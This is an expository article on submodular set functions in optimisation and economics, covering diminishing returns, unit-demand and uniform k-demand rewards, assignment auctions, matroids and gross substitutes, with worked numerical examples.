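# Submodular reward functions: diminishing returns, unit-demand and uniform k-demand rewards, and what they make easy or hard to compute

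## Set functions, monotonicity and diminishing returns

A submodular function is a function on sets with diminishing returns, meaning that an element never adds more value to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Sensors with overlapping views and goods that partly replace one another both have diminishing returns. Economists call this property decreasing marginal utility. It is also central to combinatorial optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best option among finitely many, usually too many to check one by one.

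A reward function is a set function that measures what a group of agents, items or actions is worth together. Economists call it a valuation. Finding the best group under an arbitrary reward function can require examining every group. If the function is submodular, a fast algorithm can often guarantee a fixed share of the best possible value, and for some simple rewards it achieves the best value exactly. Two simple cases are unit-demand rewards, where only the best element of a group counts, and uniform k-demand rewards, where each element adds the same amount until the group has k elements, and further elements add nothing. The guarantee depends on the problem and on how the algorithm gets information about the function.

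### Values and marginal values

Let U be a finite collection of n elements. A set function f assigns a number f(S) to every subset S of U, including the empty set ∅ and U itself. It is normalised if f(∅) = 0. It is monotone if adding an element never lowers the value, so that f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever S ⊆ T (every element of S is also in T). The marginal value of an element i is what it adds to a set S:

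f(i | S) = f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S).

A set function f is additive if each element has a fixed value and f(S) is the sum of the values of the elements in S. An element's marginal value is then the same whatever set it is added to. Most reward functions in this subject are normalised and monotone, and *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025), a survey of how to pay agents whose efforts combine, considers only functions with both properties.

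As an example, take a building with five rooms and three sensors. Sensor a watches rooms 1, 2 and 3, sensor b watches rooms 3 and 4, and sensor c watches rooms 4 and 5. Let f(S) be the number of rooms that at least one sensor in S watches. Three elements have eight subsets:

| Set S | Rooms under watch | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 |
| {a} | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| {b} | 3, 4 | 2 |
| {c} | 4, 5 | 2 |
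| {a, b} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| {a, c} | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| {b, c} | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| {a, b, c} | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

This f is normalised and monotone. It is not additive, because the separate values 3, 2 and 2 add up to 7 and there are only five rooms. Sensor b adds two rooms to the empty set, but only room 4 to {a}, only room 3 to {c}, and nothing to {a, c}. Sensor c still adds two rooms to {a}, because a and c have no room in common.

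In a coverage function, each element covers part of a collection, and f(S) is the size or total weight of everything the elements of S cover. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, give the example of spectrum licences for overlapping regions, which a buyer might value by the total population they reach. Every coverage function is monotone and has diminishing returns. Adding an element i to S increases f by the size or weight of whatever i covers that S does not. If T contains S, then T leaves no more uncovered than S does, so i adds no more to T than to S.

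### Two definitions and why they agree

There are two standard definitions of a submodular function:

1. Falling marginal values: f(i | S) ≥ f(i | T) whenever S ⊆ T and i is not in T.
2. Union and intersection: f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for all sets S and T.

Condition 1 is easier to interpret, but condition 2 is often easier to calculate with. For the sensors, take S = {a, b} and T = {a, c}. The left side of condition 2 is 4 + 5 = 9 and the right side is 5 + 3 = 8. They differ by 1 because sensors b and c both watch room 4 and a does not, so the left side counts that room twice and the right side counts it once.

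Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a short proof that the two conditions are equivalent.

*Condition 2 implies condition 1.* Take S ⊆ T and an element i outside T. Apply condition 2 to the sets S ∪ {i} and T. Their union is T ∪ {i}, and their intersection is S, because i is not in T. So

f(S ∪ {i}) + f(T) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) + f(S).

Subtracting f(S) + f(T) from both sides gives f(i | S) ≥ f(i | T).

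*Condition 1 implies condition 2.* Let v₁, …, vᵣ be the elements of S that are not in T. Start with two sets, S ∩ T and T, and add v₁, …, vᵣ to both, one at a time and in the same order. At every step the first set lies inside the second and the next element is in neither, so by condition 1 that element adds at least as much to the first set as to the second. Over all r steps the first set grows from S ∩ T to S, and the second grows from T to S ∪ T. Adding up the gains gives

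f(S) − f(S ∩ T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) − f(T),

which is condition 2 with its terms rearranged. If S has no elements outside T, both sides are zero and there is nothing to prove.

A third version makes it easier to check a table of values. Schrijver, in *Submodular functions and polymatroids*, proves that it is enough to test f(i | S) ≥ f(i | S ∪ {j}) for every set S and every two different elements i and j outside it. This works because one can build any larger set T from S one element at a time, and the marginal value of i cannot rise at any step. Three sensors require six comparisons, since each of the three pairs is tested with and without the remaining sensor in S. All six hold, and the two for the pair a and c hold with equality, as expected for sensors that share no room.

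Condition 2 also shows that under a normalised submodular function, a set is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The converse is false, as Lehmann and colleagues show with three identical items, where one is worth 2, two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. No bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts, but the second item adds 1 and the third adds 2.

### Monotone and submodular are independent properties

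Suppose a lock needs two keys, and f(S) is 1 if S contains both keys and 0 otherwise. Adding a key never lowers f, so f is monotone. But a key adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to a set containing the other key, so f is not submodular. Mathematicians call functions with increasing returns like this supermodular.

A function can also be submodular but not monotone. The cut function of a graph counts the edges that have exactly one end in S. For a graph with two points, u and w, joined by a single edge, its values are 0 for the empty set, 1 for {u}, 1 for {w} and 0 for {u, w}. Point w adds 1 to the empty set and −1 to {u}. The marginal values fall, so the function is submodular, but one of them is negative, so it is not monotone.

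Subtracting a fixed cost for each element from a monotone submodular function can also produce a submodular function that is not monotone. Each element's marginal values all drop by the same amount, so they still diminish as the set grows, but adding an element that contributes less than it costs now lowers the total. For example, if each sensor costs half as much as a room is worth, {a, c} has a net value of 4, and adding b lowers it to 3.5. Vondrák (2007), in *Submodularity in Combinatorial Optimization*, remarks that every submodular function is a monotone submodular function minus an additive one. For the single edge, giving every non-empty set the value 2 and subtracting 1 per element produces the values 0, 1, 1, 0.

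### Operations that keep both properties

The sum of two monotone submodular functions is also monotone and submodular, because the inequalities that define these properties can be added. Multiplying by a positive constant also keeps both properties. Reward functions can therefore be built from simple pieces. For example, a coverage function is a sum with one term per room, where each term is 1 if some sensor in S watches that room and 0 otherwise.

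Capping a monotone submodular function f preserves diminishing returns. Capping replaces f(S) with the smaller of f(S) and a constant q, as when a client will pay for at most four rooms. In the sensor table, a cap of 4 changes only the two values of 5, which become 4. Let S ⊆ T and let i be outside T. If f(T) is already at least q, then after capping i adds nothing to T, and it cannot add less than nothing to S. Otherwise, i adds to T the smaller of f(i | T) and the remaining gap q − f(T), and it adds to S the smaller of f(i | S) and q − f(S). Both numbers are at least as large for S as for T, the first because f is submodular and the second because f is monotone.

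The argument uses monotonicity, and without it the result is false. Schrijver gives a counterexample with two elements: f(∅) = 1, f({a}) = 0, f({b}) = 2 and f({a, b}) = 1. This f satisfies condition 2 with equality. Capping at 1 changes only f({b}), which falls to 1. The left side of the condition is then 0 + 1 and the right side is 1 + 1, so the capped function violates it.

Taking the larger of two functions is not safe either, even when both are additive. Suppose a team of three people, x, y and z, can do one of two jobs. On the first job x is worth 2 and the others nothing. On the second job y and z are worth 2 each and x nothing. Each job alone gives an additive function. If the team always picks the better job, its value is the larger of the two:

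- {x}, {x, y} and {x, z} are each worth 2;
- {x, y, z} is worth 4.

Person z adds nothing to {x} but adds 2 to {x, y}, because switching jobs gives a higher value when y and z are both present. Lehmann and colleagues give a similar example built from four additive functions. The minimum of two additive functions can also fail to be submodular. If one function counts copies of the first key and the other counts copies of the second, their minimum gives the lock example. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) states that, in general, neither the maximum nor the minimum preserves submodularity. Capping is a special case of the minimum that does preserve it, because one of the two functions is constant and the other is monotone.

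### Value queries and demand queries

Writing out all the values is practical for three sensors but impractical for many more. A collection of n elements has 2ⁿ subsets, so 30 elements require 1,073,741,824 values, and each further element doubles the number. Some functions have a short description. The sensor function needs only a list of rooms for each sensor, and a cut function needs only the graph. However, Vondrák notes that the number of submodular functions on n elements is doubly exponential in n, even if all values are whole numbers between 0 and n. There are far fewer short descriptions than that, so not every submodular function can have one.

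Algorithms for general reward functions therefore treat f as a black box and query it. In a value query, the algorithm submits a set S and receives f(S). In a demand query, it submits a price for each element and receives a set S that maximizes f(S) minus the total price of S. A shopper who looks at the price tags and picks the best basket in effect answers a demand query.

If each sensor costs 1, the answer to the demand query is {a, c}, which is worth 5 and costs 2. If the prices are 2.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 1.5 for c, the answer is {b}, which leaves a surplus of 1.5. No other set leaves more than 1. So a sensor that adds nothing to the other two can still be the best purchase if its price is low enough.

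Demand queries are the stronger tool. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, proved that an algorithm can work out the answer to one value query from m·t demand queries, where m is the number of items and t the number of bits needed to write down a value. In the other direction the cost can be exponential. Their example is a buyer who values every set at twice its size, except for one hidden set of exactly half the items, which is worth 2 more. Price every item slightly above 2, and the hidden set is the only one worth buying, so a single demand query reveals it. An algorithm with only value queries has to test the half-size sets one after another. With 30 items there are 155,117,520 of these, and in the worst case it must test all but one. (This buyer's function is not submodular, since the last item that completes the hidden set adds 4 where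 earlier ones added 2.)

### Approximation ratios and schemes

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For a black-box function, the number of queries must also be polynomial. Many problems with submodular rewards have no known efficient algorithm that always finds the optimum, so researchers look for one that guarantees a share of the optimum on every instance. This guaranteed share, a number between 0 and 1, is the approximation ratio. If only two sensors can be installed, the best pair is {a, c} with 5 rooms, and an algorithm that returned {a, b} would reach 4/5 of the optimum, though its ratio could be lower because it might do worse on other instances. Some authors, including Feldman, use the inverse, so a "2-approximation" has ratio 1/2. "Within a factor c" likewise means a share of at least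 1/c.

For some problems one can get as close to the optimum as one likes by spending more time. An approximation scheme takes an error ε > 0 as part of its input and returns a solution worth at least 1 − ε times the optimum. There are three grades, which differ in how the running time depends on ε:

- A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, but the power may grow as ε shrinks.
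- An efficient PTAS (EPTAS) has a fixed power of n, multiplied by a factor that depends only on ε and may be enormous.
- A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

The differences are large in practice. With n = 100 elements, typical running times of the three kinds come to roughly the following numbers of steps:

| Scheme | Example of a running time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
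|---|---|---|---|
| PTAS | n^(1/ε) | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| EPTAS | 2^(1/ε) · n² | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| FPTAS | n²/ε | 10⁵ | 2 · 10⁵ |

### Limits on queries and NP-hardness

Proofs that no efficient algorithm can do better than a certain ratio come in two kinds, and they rest on different grounds.

A query limit bounds the information an algorithm can get about f, so more computing between queries cannot overcome it. In Blumrosen and Nisan's hidden-set example, the answers fit several different functions until the algorithm has tested nearly all the half-size sets. Proving such a limit requires no unproved assumption, but the limit applies only to algorithms that learn about f through the queries in question. It may disappear if the algorithm can also read a description of f.

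A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Such an algorithm would prove that P = NP, which most researchers believe to be false. NP-hardness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, but it can apply even when the whole function is available in a compact form. Answering a demand query for a submodular function is NP-hard, and Feige and Jozeph (2014) state in *Demand Queries with Preprocessing* that finding even an approximate answer is NP-hard. Demand queries are easier for some subclasses of the submodular functions, such as gross substitutes, for which a simple greedy procedure answers every query.

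Limits on value queries and limits from NP-hardness can differ for closely related problems. Vondrák shows that maximising a non-negative submodular function, not necessarily monotone, with no restriction on the size of the set, requires exponentially many value queries for any ratio above 1/2, whatever the computing power. For functions with a compact description, he proves NP-hardness only for ratios above 3/4. For the cut function of a graph that the algorithm can read, Goemans and Williamson reached a ratio of 0.878 in 1995. The bound of 1/2 for black-box functions therefore need not apply when the algorithm has access to the function's structure.

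### Origins

The subject grew out of the theory of matroids, which Hassler Whitney introduced in 1935. A matroid is a rule that declares some subsets of a finite collection independent. Every subset of an independent set must be independent, and for any set S, all independent subsets of S that cannot be enlarged within S must have the same size, called the rank of S. The standard example is a set of columns of a matrix, where independent means linearly independent. Whitney observed that the rank satisfies condition 2, although Schrijver also credits Bergmann (1929).

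For thirty years hardly anyone connected this with optimization. *The Coming of the Matroids* (Cunningham, 2012) credits the change largely to Jack Edmonds, a mathematician at the US National Bureau of Standards, who organised the first matroid conference in 1964 and later recalled finding no more than six people who had heard the word "matroid". In *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm*, Edmonds (1971) showed that matroids are exactly the independence systems in which the greedy method, which always takes the heaviest element that still fits, finds a best solution for every choice of weights. He also extended the method from matroid ranks to submodular functions in general.

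In those problems the quantity to maximise was additive and submodularity described the constraints. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) studied the case where the objective itself is submodular. They proved that choosing k elements greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value when the function is also monotone and normalised. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) gave an early bound on what any algorithm can guarantee with a given number of computations.

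Economists had long assumed decreasing marginal utilities without asking what the assumption meant for computation. Lehmann and colleagues studied this question for combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid on bundles of different items. They argued that submodular valuations are the right way to formalize the economists' assumption, and placed them in a hierarchy between gross substitutes and broader classes without complementarities. An efficient algorithm can find the best allocation when every buyer's valuation satisfies gross substitutes, but the same problem is NP-hard for submodular valuations.

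## Unit-demand rewards, where only the best element counts

A unit-demand reward gives a group the value of its best element. It fits a buyer who needs one flat, or a team that drafts several designs and submits only the best. Each element i has a fixed value vᵢ ≥ 0, and f(S) is the largest vᵢ among the elements of S, with f(∅) = 0. If there are n elements, their n values determine all 2ⁿ values of f, so an algorithm can learn f from one value query per element. The name comes from auctions, where a unit-demand bidder wants at most one item.

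### Marginal values and demand queries

Adding i to S raises the value only if vᵢ is larger than the best value already in S. The new value is then vᵢ, so

f(i | S) = max(0, vᵢ − f(S)).

*A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025) derives monotonicity and submodularity from this formula. The marginal value is never negative, so f is monotone. If S ⊆ T, then f(S) ≤ f(T), so the formula subtracts at least as much for T as for S. Hence f(i | S) ≥ f(i | T), and f is submodular. For an agent who values items x, y and z at 9, 8 and 2, item y adds 8 to the empty set, 6 to {z} and nothing to {x}.

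A unit-demand function is a maximum of additive functions, one for each element. It always has diminishing returns, because each of the additive functions gives a positive value to only one element, so two elements together are worth no more than the better of them alone. Other maximums of additive functions can violate diminishing returns, as the example of the team with two possible jobs showed.

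Demand queries are also easy to answer. In a set of several elements, all but the best add to the price without adding to the value, so an agent loses nothing by dropping them. The agent can therefore compute vᵢ − pᵢ for each element, where pᵢ is its price, and buy the element with the largest difference, or nothing if no difference is positive. At prices of 5, 3 and 0 for x, y and z, the agent above gets differences of 4, 5 and 2, so it buys y. If the price of x or z rises, the difference for y is still 5 and still the largest, so the agent still buys y. The same argument works for any values and prices, so every unit-demand function satisfies gross substitutes.

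### The assignment problem

Now suppose three unit-demand agents divide the items x, y and z to maximise the sum of their values, and each item can go to only one agent. An agent with two items gets only the value of the better one, so some best division gives each agent exactly one item. Finding such a division is the assignment problem, also known as maximum-weight bipartite matching.

| Agent | x | y | z |
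|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Repeatedly taking the largest remaining entry and crossing out its row and column always secures at least half of the optimum, as *Random Proposals* (2026) recalls, but it can miss the optimum because it cannot undo an early choice. Here it gives x to A for 9, y to C for 5 and z to B for 3, a total of 17. The optimum is 18, with y for A, z for B and x for C. Giving x to A was a mistake because A values x only 1 more than y, while C values it 2 more.

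An augmenting-path method can undo earlier choices. It brings in the agents one at a time. A new agent may take a free item, or take someone else's item, in which case the displaced agent looks for another, and so on until somebody takes a free one. Such a chain is an augmenting path, and the method picks the one with the largest net gain:

1. A enters and takes x. The total is 9.
2. B enters. Taking y would add 4. Taking x adds 8 and moves A to y, which costs 1, so the net gain is 7 and the total is 16.
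3. C enters. Taking z would add 1. Taking x adds 7 and moves B from x to z, which costs 5, so the net gain is 2 and the total is 18.

After each step the assignment is the best possible for the agents who have entered so far. A shortest-path calculation finds the best chain without listing them all. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, solves the problem in a number of steps proportional to n³. With 30 agents and 30 items, n³ is 27,000, while there are about 2.7 · 10³² possible assignments. For whole-number values, *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of agent-item pairs, apart from factors that depend on the size of the values.

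### Auctions and prices

An auction makes the same repair by raising the price of items that several agents want. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes a version in which all prices start at zero. An agent without an item bids on the one with the largest net value (value minus price), raising its price until its net value equals that of the agent's second choice. The bidder then takes the item from any agent that held it.

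| Bid | Agent | Net values of x, y, z | Item | New price | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9, 8, 2 | x | 1 | nobody |
| 2 | B | 7, 4, 3 | x | 4 | A |
| 3 | C | 3, 5, 1 | y | 2 | nobody |
| 4 | A | 5, 6, 2 | y | 3 | C |
| 5 | C | 3, 2, 1 | x | 5 | B |
| 6 | B | 3, 1, 3 | z | 0 | nobody |

In the last bid, x and z are equally good for B, who takes the free one. The auction ends with the optimal assignment and prices of 5, 3 and 0.

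We can also use these prices to prove that 18 is the optimum without going through the other assignments. The total value of any complete assignment equals the agents' net values plus the sum of the prices. At the final prices, A can get a net value of at most 5, B at most 3 and C at most 2, and the prices add up to 8, so no assignment can be worth more than 5 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 18. The auction's assignment reaches this bound because every agent gets an item that is best for them at these prices.

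Ties can prevent this version from finishing. Bertsekas gives an example with three agents who all value two items equally and a third item at zero. Two agents hold the good items, and the third agent is indifferent between them. The third agent's bid displaces a holder without raising the price, the displaced agent then does the same, and this can go on forever. Raising the price by a small extra amount ε with every bid fixes the problem. Each agent then ends up with an item whose net value is within ε of the best available, so the total is within nε of the optimum. If all values are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/n, the assignment is optimal.

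Economists call such a combination of prices and assignment a Walrasian equilibrium. Goldner, in *Walrasian Equilibria in the Unit-Demand Setting*, requires that every agent get a favourite item at the given prices and that any unsold item have a price of zero. Several sets of prices can support the same assignment. Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, in *Multi-Item Auctions*, describe one auction that reaches the equilibrium prices that are best for the bidders and another that approximates those prices as closely as desired. In the example, the best prices for the bidders are 5 for x, 3 for y and 0 for z, because B accepts z only if x costs at least 5 more than z, and C accepts x only if y is at most 2 cheaper than x. Murota and Shioura (2026), in *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model*, extend this kind of auction to several units of each item and to bidders who want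 more than one.

Maximising the seller's revenue is a different problem, since a seller can gain by withholding items. If two identical items are for sale, and one agent values an item at 10 and another at 1, the seller can charge at most 1 each to sell both, earning 2. Selling only one item at a price of 10 earns 10. Maehara, Kawase and colleagues, in *Optimal Pricing for Submodular Valuations with Bounded Curvature*, cite a proof by Guruswami and others that finding the most profitable prices for unit-demand buyers is APX-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Efficient algorithms can find the best assignment for these buyers, but no known efficient algorithm finds the most profitable prices.

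### OXS functions: matching elements to slots

The assignment problem also defines a new reward function. Treat the agents A, B and C as slots, each of which can hold one element, and let f(S) be the weight of the best matching between the elements of S and the slots. This is an OXS function. The letters come from the bidding operations OR and XOR. XOR takes the larger of two values, so applying it to single items gives a unit-demand function. OR divides a set between two functions in the best way. The table above gives:

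| S | {x} | {y} | {z} | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} | {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(S) | 9 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Element y adds 8 to the empty set, 7 to {x} and 6 to {x, z}. In the last case, y adds less than the 8 it earns in slot A because, without y, element x moves from slot C to slot A and recovers 2 of the lost 8. In larger examples, removing one element can set off a long chain of such moves. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, use these chains to show that contracts with OXS rewards have no PTAS unless P = NP.

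Computing f(S) and answering demand queries are both easy when the slots and weights are known. To answer a demand query, one subtracts each element's price from all its weights and finds the best matching. Lehmann and colleagues observe that dividing items among several agents with OXS rewards is also a single matching problem, since all the agents' slots can go into the same graph.

Every OXS function satisfies gross substitutes, because unit-demand functions do and OR preserves the property. OR does not preserve submodularity in general. In an example by Lehmann and colleagues, one buyer values three items at 3, 5 and 3, with the total capped at 6, and another values them at 1, 2 and 0, with no cap. Both functions are submodular. When the items are divided between the buyers to maximize their combined value, adding item 1 raises that value by 1 if only item 2 is available, but by 2 if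 items 2 and 3 are.

Some gross substitutes functions are not OXS. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with four elements a, b, c and d, each worth 10 alone. Every larger set is worth 19, except {a, c} and {b, d}, which are worth 15. If slots could represent this function, all four elements would have their weight of 10 at the same slot, because no pair is worth 20. Since {a, c} is worth 15, neither a nor c could be worth more than 5 at any other slot, and the same would hold for b and d. Then {a, b} would be worth at most 15, but it is worth 19.

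### Facility location: adding over users

In an OXS function, each element serves one slot. If an element can serve every user at once, the natural total is the sum of each user's value for their best element. This is the facility-location function, where the elements are possible sites for a facility, such as a clinic, and each customer uses the open site most valuable to them. In the table for A, B and C, x alone is worth 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 when all three can share it, and the other two items add nothing.

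Alexanderian gives an example with four customers and five sites:

| Customer | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Opening sites 2, 4 and 5 gives 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.75 = 3.00. Site 2 alone is worth 1.85, but adding it to sites 4 and 5 raises the total by only 0.15, because only customer 1 would switch to it. The function is monotone and submodular because it is a sum of unit-demand functions. It is also a coverage function. Suppose each customer has a line, and each site covers the part of that line from 0 up to the site's value for that customer. The open sites then cover a length on each customer's line equal to the largest of their values for that customer.

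However, a sum of unit-demand rewards may not have the gross substitutes property, even though each reward has it. Suppose there are two users and three elements. Element a serves only the first user, b serves only the second, and c serves both, and each user gains 1 from being served. If a, b and c are priced at 0, 0.5 and 1, the best purchase is {a, b}, with a surplus of 1.5. If the price of a rises to 1, the best purchase is {c}, with a surplus of 1. The buyer drops b even though its price did not change, which violates gross substitutes. Lehmann and colleagues use the same function, with all values and prices doubled, to show that some submodular functions do not satisfy gross substitutes.

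Choosing the best group of a fixed size is also hard. Suppose each user gains 1 from the elements that serve them and 0 from the rest. The total reward of a group of k elements equals the number of users exactly when the group serves all of them. Deciding whether such a group exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Demand queries are hard for the same reason. If each element costs 0.5, adding one that serves an unserved user always adds more reward than it costs, so the best purchase uses as few elements as possible to serve everyone who can be served.

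One application is choosing a few representative examples from a large data set. Each data point acts as a user, and the value of an example to that user is the similarity between the two. Karimi, Lucic and colleagues (2017) treat this as a facility-location problem in *Stochastic Submodular Maximization*. They also note that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for weighted coverage functions can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best value for a group of fixed size.

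For a single user these problems are trivial, since any group that contains the user's favourite element has the highest possible value. But several users can have different favourites, and the group may be too small to include them all. A sum of functions that are each easy to maximize can therefore be hard to maximize, even though it is still submodular and its value is easy to compute for any given group.

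## Uniform k-demand rewards, which grow evenly up to a limit

A uniform k-demand reward grows by the same amount v with each element until the group has k elements, and then stops growing:

f(S) = v · min(|S|, k),

where |S| is the number of elements in S. A removal firm that needs k drivers for the day, all equally good, values a group of drivers in this way. The name and the formula appear in Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025), *One Action Too Many*, a paper on paying teams under a budget.

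If k = n, the limit never matters, so f(S) = v·|S|, an additive function with equal values. If k = 1, every non-empty set is worth v, so f is a unit-demand function with equal values. If we know that a function is uniform k-demand, we need only two value queries to learn all of it, because a single element is worth v and the whole collection is worth v·k.

The same function also appears in economics under other names. *Optimal Multi-Unit Mechanisms with Private Demands* (Devanur, Haghpanah and Psomas, 2017) studies a seller with unlimited copies of one item and a buyer who values n copies at v·min(n, d). The seller knows only the probabilities of different values v and capacities d. The most profitable scheme may involve selling lottery tickets. But if the probabilities satisfy a condition called decreasing marginal revenue, a list with one price for each quantity is optimal, and an efficient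 algorithm can find it.

### Other meanings of k-demand

Many authors use "k-demand" for a broader class, in which elements can have different values and f(S) is the sum of the k largest values in S. *Online Fair Division With Subsidy* (Kulkarni, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) and *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019) both use the term this way. A function in this class is unit-demand if k = 1, additive if k = n, and uniform if all the values are equal.

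If items x, y and z have values 9, 8 and 2, and k = 2, then {x, y} is worth 17, {x, z} is worth 11 and {y, z} is worth 10. All three items together are worth 17, because only the two most valuable items count. Item y adds 8 to {x} but only 6 to {x, z}, where it replaces z. Under a uniform reward, an element adds either v or nothing, but here it can also add part of its value.

*Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (2020) uses the name *k-demand* even more broadly, for a buyer with a separate value for every set of up to k items. With 30 items and k = 3 there are 4,525 such sets, so the buyer can list all the values and an algorithm needs no queries. These functions need not have diminishing returns. For example, the lock that opens only with two keys is a 2-demand function in this sense, but it is not submodular.

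### Functions that depend only on the size of the group

Uniform k-demand functions are submodular because their value is a concave function of the number of elements in the set. More generally, suppose f depends only on the size of the set, so f(S) = g(|S|). Adding a new element to a set of size s increases f by g(s + 1) − g(s), whichever element it is. The function g is concave if these increments never rise as s grows, and f is submodular exactly when g is concave.

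*If g is concave, f is submodular.* Let S ⊆ T and let i be outside T. Since T is at least as large as S, the increment of g at |T| is at most its increment at |S|, so f(i | T) ≤ f(i | S).

*If f is submodular, g is concave.* Take any set S of size s and two elements i and j outside it. Element i adds g(s + 1) − g(s) to S and g(s + 2) − g(s + 1) to S ∪ {j}. Since f is submodular, the second increment is no larger than the first. This holds for every s up to n − 2, so the increments never rise.

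For a uniform k-demand function, the increments are v for the first k elements and 0 after that. With n = 5, k = 3 and v = 2, the values for groups of size 0 to 5 are 0, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6. The increments are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. They never rise, so f is submodular.

### Matroids and their rank functions

The fact about concave functions does not cover unit-demand or general k-demand functions, because their value depends on which elements are present. Matroids cover all of these cases. A matroid specifies which sets are independent, and the rank of a set S is the size of its largest independent subset.

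In a uniform matroid, a set is independent if it has at most k elements, so the rank of a set S is min(|S|, k). In a partition matroid, the elements are divided into categories, and each category has its own limit. For example, a hospital shift may have room for two nurses and one doctor. If three nurses and two doctors are available, the rank of the whole staff is 3, and the rank of the three nurses is 2. *Market Pricing for Matroid Rank Valuations* (2020) describes a partition matroid as a direct sum of uniform matroids, meaning that each category is a uniform matroid and the rank of a set is the sum of its ranks in each category.

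A limit on total weight usually does not produce a matroid. In a matroid, all the allowed sets that cannot be extended have the same size. Suppose a bag holds a weight of 2, and elements a, b and c weigh 2, 1 and 1. Then {a} and {b, c} both fill the bag, but they have different sizes.

Under a matroid rank function, adding an element raises a set's value by either 0 or 1, so a set is never worth more than its number of elements. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Rado Valuations* (2020) restates the known converse that every normalised monotone submodular function f with whole-number values and f(S) ≤ |S| for every set S is the rank function of some matroid. The matroid's independent sets are those with f(S) = |S|.

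In the weighted version, each element has a weight, and f(S) is the largest total weight of an independent subset of S. Several of the simplest reward functions are weighted rank functions of a uniform matroid:

| Reward function | Largest independent set | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | 1 element | any |
| Uniform k-demand | k elements | all equal to v |
| General k-demand | k elements | any |
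| Additive | n elements | any |

Weighted rank functions are also submodular. To see why, number the elements so that their weights fall, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ, and let r be the matroid's rank. Edmonds's greedy method goes through the elements of S in this order and finds the heaviest independent subset. Among the first j elements of the collection, it keeps exactly as many as the rank of the part of S that lies there. The total weight is therefore

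f(S) = Σⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁) · r(S ∩ {1, …, j}), with wₙ₊₁ = 0.

Each term is a submodular function multiplied by a nonnegative number, so the sum is submodular. For the items worth 9, 8 and 2 with k = 2, the formula gives 1·1 + 6·2 + 2·2 = 17 for the full set, as before.

### Gross substitutes

A reward function satisfies gross substitutes if raising some prices never forces a buyer to drop an element whose price did not change. More precisely, let S be a best purchase at prices p, and raise some of the prices to get q. Then at least one best purchase at q (there may be ties) must contain every element of S whose price stayed the same. Kelso and Crawford introduced the condition in 1982 for firms that hire workers, according to Paes Leme's survey *Gross Substitutability*.

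With a uniform k-demand reward, a best purchase consists of the k cheapest elements, leaving out any that cost more than v. Suppose the removal firm needs two drivers, each worth 10, and four drivers charge 3, 5, 6 and 12. The firm hires the drivers who charge 3 and 5. If the cheapest driver raises their price to 8, the firm hires the drivers who charge 5 and 6. When one driver's price rises, the others stay where they were in the price ranking or move closer to the cheapest, so the firm never has to drop a driver whose price hasn't changed.

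Gul and Stacchetti proved that every gross substitutes function is submodular. For a monotone function, the proof uses only one price change. Let S be a set, and let i and j be two elements outside it. Suppose S and j are free, i costs f(i | S ∪ {j}), and everything else is too expensive to buy. Then S ∪ {i, j} is a best purchase, because i costs exactly what it adds. If the price of j rises until j is also too expensive, then S ∪ {i} is a best purchase by gross substitutes, so i adds at least its price to S. Hence f(i | S) ≥ f(i | S ∪ {j}), which is the pairwise test for submodularity.

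Checking the price definition directly would require going through infinitely many prices. An equivalent definition uses only the values of f. Paes Leme credits it to Reijnierse, Gellekom and Potters: a function satisfies gross substitutes exactly when it is submodular and meets the triplet condition, which requires

f(i | S) + f({j, l} | S) ≤ max( f(j | S) + f({i, l} | S), f(l | S) + f({i, j} | S) )

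for every set S and any three different elements i, j and l outside it. Here f({j, l} | S) is what j and l together add to S.

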